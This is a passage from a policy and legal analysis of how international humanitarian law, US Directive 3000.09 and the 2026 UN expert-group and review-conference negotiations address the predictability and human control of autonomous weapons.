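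The proportionality rule has a gap when nobody knows how a weapon will behave. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected from the information available. A commander with almost no information about her weapon could argue that such a person would not have expected the harm it caused. The duty to take precautions partly closes this gap by requiring her to find out what she feasibly can. The protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as it requires, but it doesn't specify how much evidence about a weapon's behaviour she needs before using it.

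### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires each member state to review any new weapon that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". It mainly considers how it expects its forces to use the weapon, and it does not have to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

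This procedure works less well for a network than for a rifle, which behaves much the same whoever stands next to its user. Suppose a force connects 20 sensors, five analysis programs and ten launchers, and any sensor can pass data through any program to any launcher, making 1,000 possible chains. Lawyers who review the ten launchers may correctly find that each one hits the target it is given, while the dangerous error arises in a chain that no one examined. Replacing one program changes 200 of the chains, even though the launchers stay the same.

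Lawyers can reduce the problem by approving a weapon only for use with listed sensors and a particular software version, and by requiring a new review when either changes. They still depend on test results, and testing the parts separately often reveals little about how the whole system will behave. A review also can't cover how the weapon will interact with the enemy's machines, because the reviewing state doesn't know how those machines are programmed.

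### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and replaced by a revised version in January 2023. Both versions define failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". They list "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes, along with software errors, enemy deception and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Patriot's shooting down of the British Tornado would count as a failure under this definition, because the system performed roughly as designed but not as intended.

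Both versions also call for realistic tests that include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can't write a test for behaviour they haven't anticipated, so in practice they can only look for problems with methods such as joint exercises and stress testing. The directive requires retesting when the software changes, to check that safety features still work.

The 2012 version required weapons to work against adaptive adversaries and complete their attacks within the time the commander intended. The 2023 version added that they must work despite the enemy's "realistic and practicable countermeasures" and keep their attacks within limits on area and other conditions. It also added the department's ethical principles for AI. Both versions call for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they leave the department to decide what is appropriate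 and don't require a person to approve each attack.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. But both versions of the rules exempt supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons don't select people as targets. The exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The Patriot and Aegis accidents happened in this type of defence.

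The department can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. Because the directive is an internal order, the department can also rewrite it without asking Congress, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording needs to check whether it has since been amended.

### A new prohibition or the existing law?

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that restrict the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because some of them may be wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.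 A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), many states at a UN General Assembly meeting in May 2025 called for a treaty, and most of them wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems.

Russia and the United States are among the states that think existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. At a meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that it wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the meeting.

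There are good arguments for relying on existing law and national rules instead of a new treaty. Existing law applies whatever technology an attacker uses, so new inventions don't make it outdated. National rules such as the US directive can be more detailed than a treaty, and a government can revise them quickly. A treaty might also fail to bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

Existing law and national testing are much weaker at letting states check each other's weapons. If one country's secret review finds a weapon predictable enough, other states learn neither the evidence nor the standard. Austria told the same September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. A treaty would solve this only if it specified what states must know about a weapon before using it. If it only repeated the duty to avoid indiscriminate attacks, each country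 would still set its own standard.

### What could "unpredictable" mean in law?

Randomness in where a weapon strikes is compatible with the law if its distribution is known. Ordinary artillery is unpredictable in this sense, because nobody can say exactly where a shell will land. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point and the misses follow a bell curve in each direction. About one shell in 500 will then land more than 150 metres away. The gunners can't tell which shell that will be, but they know the spread and can choose targets far enough from houses.

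A legal test could instead use the error rate, but it would have to allow for how precisely testers know that rate. Suppose one weapon attacked the wrong object in 100 of 5,000 realistic trials. Its error rate is about 2%, and almost certainly between 1.5% and 2.5%. A second weapon made no mistakes in 30 trials, but with so few trials its error rate could still be as high as 10%. A rule about predictability should favour the first weapon because its error rate is known more precisely, even though a rule about reliability might favour the second.

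Averages can also hide rare attacks that kill many people. Suppose one weapon kills one civilian in every ten attacks, and another kills 100 civilians in one attack out of 1,000. Both kill an average of 0.1 civilians per attack. If "expected" harm means the average, the two are equal under the proportionality rule. But the second might violate a rule that a weapon's effects must be limited. Giving it too little ammunition to kill 100 people would help it comply, even if nobody understood the fault behind those deaths any better.

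A workable test might therefore be based on the highest error rate that is consistent with the evidence and the most harm the weapon could do before someone stopped it. The result would depend on the setting, so the weapon that made no errors in 30 trials might be acceptable against a warship far from civilian traffic, with a limit of one attack, but unacceptable in a town. This is a reason to prohibit uses whose effects nobody can foresee rather than ban a list of unpredictable weapons. Banning a whole type makes most sense for weapons that would be unpredictable in any setting, such as one that rewrites its own targeting rules during a battle.

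A legal approval should also lapse when the weapon's connections change, because the error rate behind it may no longer apply.

No such test would settle how much risk is too much, because the law sets no numerical limit, and states would probably resist one. The law also applies to each attack separately. If each of 3,000 attacks has a 0.1% chance of hitting the wrong object, a lawyer might reasonably approve every one, even though the chance of at least one such mistake is 95%.

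### What the Geneva experts agreed in September 2026

States have discussed these questions for years in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on "elements of an instrument", a term that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

A draft from July would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to be tested in "realistic and variable" conditions. It would also have banned their use where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The ICRC strongly supported these provisions.

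Some delegations objected to the predictability requirement in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said they objected because the paragraph used terms with no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. Many others considered the paragraph very important, and he tried to keep it by explaining the terms more clearly. He had also softened a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that it can be understood.

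His attempt failed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. References to design, development and ethics were also removed. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions.

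The following week, In den Bosch summarised what remains in the text. It includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea of predictability, since people have to anticipate some effects in order to understand them. But understanding a weapon is a weaker demand than predicting it, because an officer may understand very well that a classifier fails in ways nobody can foresee.

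The adopted text also restricts systems that can't comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch. Even if it leaves out the July wording on unforeseeable effects, existing law would still prohibit attacks whose effects can't be limited.

The text requires both human control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. A few hours before the group adopted the report by consensus, Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text does not require constant direct control and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission limits a person has already authorised. If other states read it the same way, someone who sets the limits and then loses contact with the weapon could still count as being in control. That person could not step in after a first mistake to prevent a second, which is often the most useful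 thing a human overseer can do.

The group had already suggested limits on targets, duration, area and scale in 2023. Earlier drafts included the ICRC's stricter rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, but the July draft omitted both that rule and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC was still asking for the ban in November.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may be the part of the adopted text that matters most for interactions. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The change made no real difference, according to In den Bosch.

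The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording probably excluded the station from the weapon, but the new wording might include it. In a network where different sensors find and confirm targets at different times, which components make up the weapon may keep changing. Sari concludes that states might have to review components under Article 36 merely because they could contribute to an attack, and says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

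A wide definition would help reviewers find hidden couplings, because it draws their attention to the whole chain. But if they had to review every sensor in a large network, the review could become a formality. To be useful, it would have to concentrate on connections that can change which target a weapon attacks.

The agreed elements are not binding. Türkiye said that they create no new obligations and should not be a step towards a treaty. It accepted the paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state follows its own existing duties. Türkiye is not a party to the protocol, so it has no duties under Article 36.

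### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In October, a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*.

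Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, Yeni Şafak reported.

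The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group, covering 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, A News reports. A binding protocol remains possible, but any state that opposes one can block it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable weapons, according to a second report by A News. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that states had excluded observers from many discussions. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was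 moving faster than diplomacy.

The outcome gives the states opposed to a treaty most of what they wanted. The work stays in a forum where they have a veto, and it concerns how existing law applies. Russia had asked in September for a new mandate that kept the group as a place for discussion.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside that forum. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might do so if the convention's members could not agree, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested starting negotiations in the General Assembly. Countries agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention in 1997. A separate treaty could restore the requirement of predictability and define it properly, but the states that had the requirement removed would not have to join. Members could also withdraw, as several European countries recently have from the mine ban because of the threat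 from Russia.
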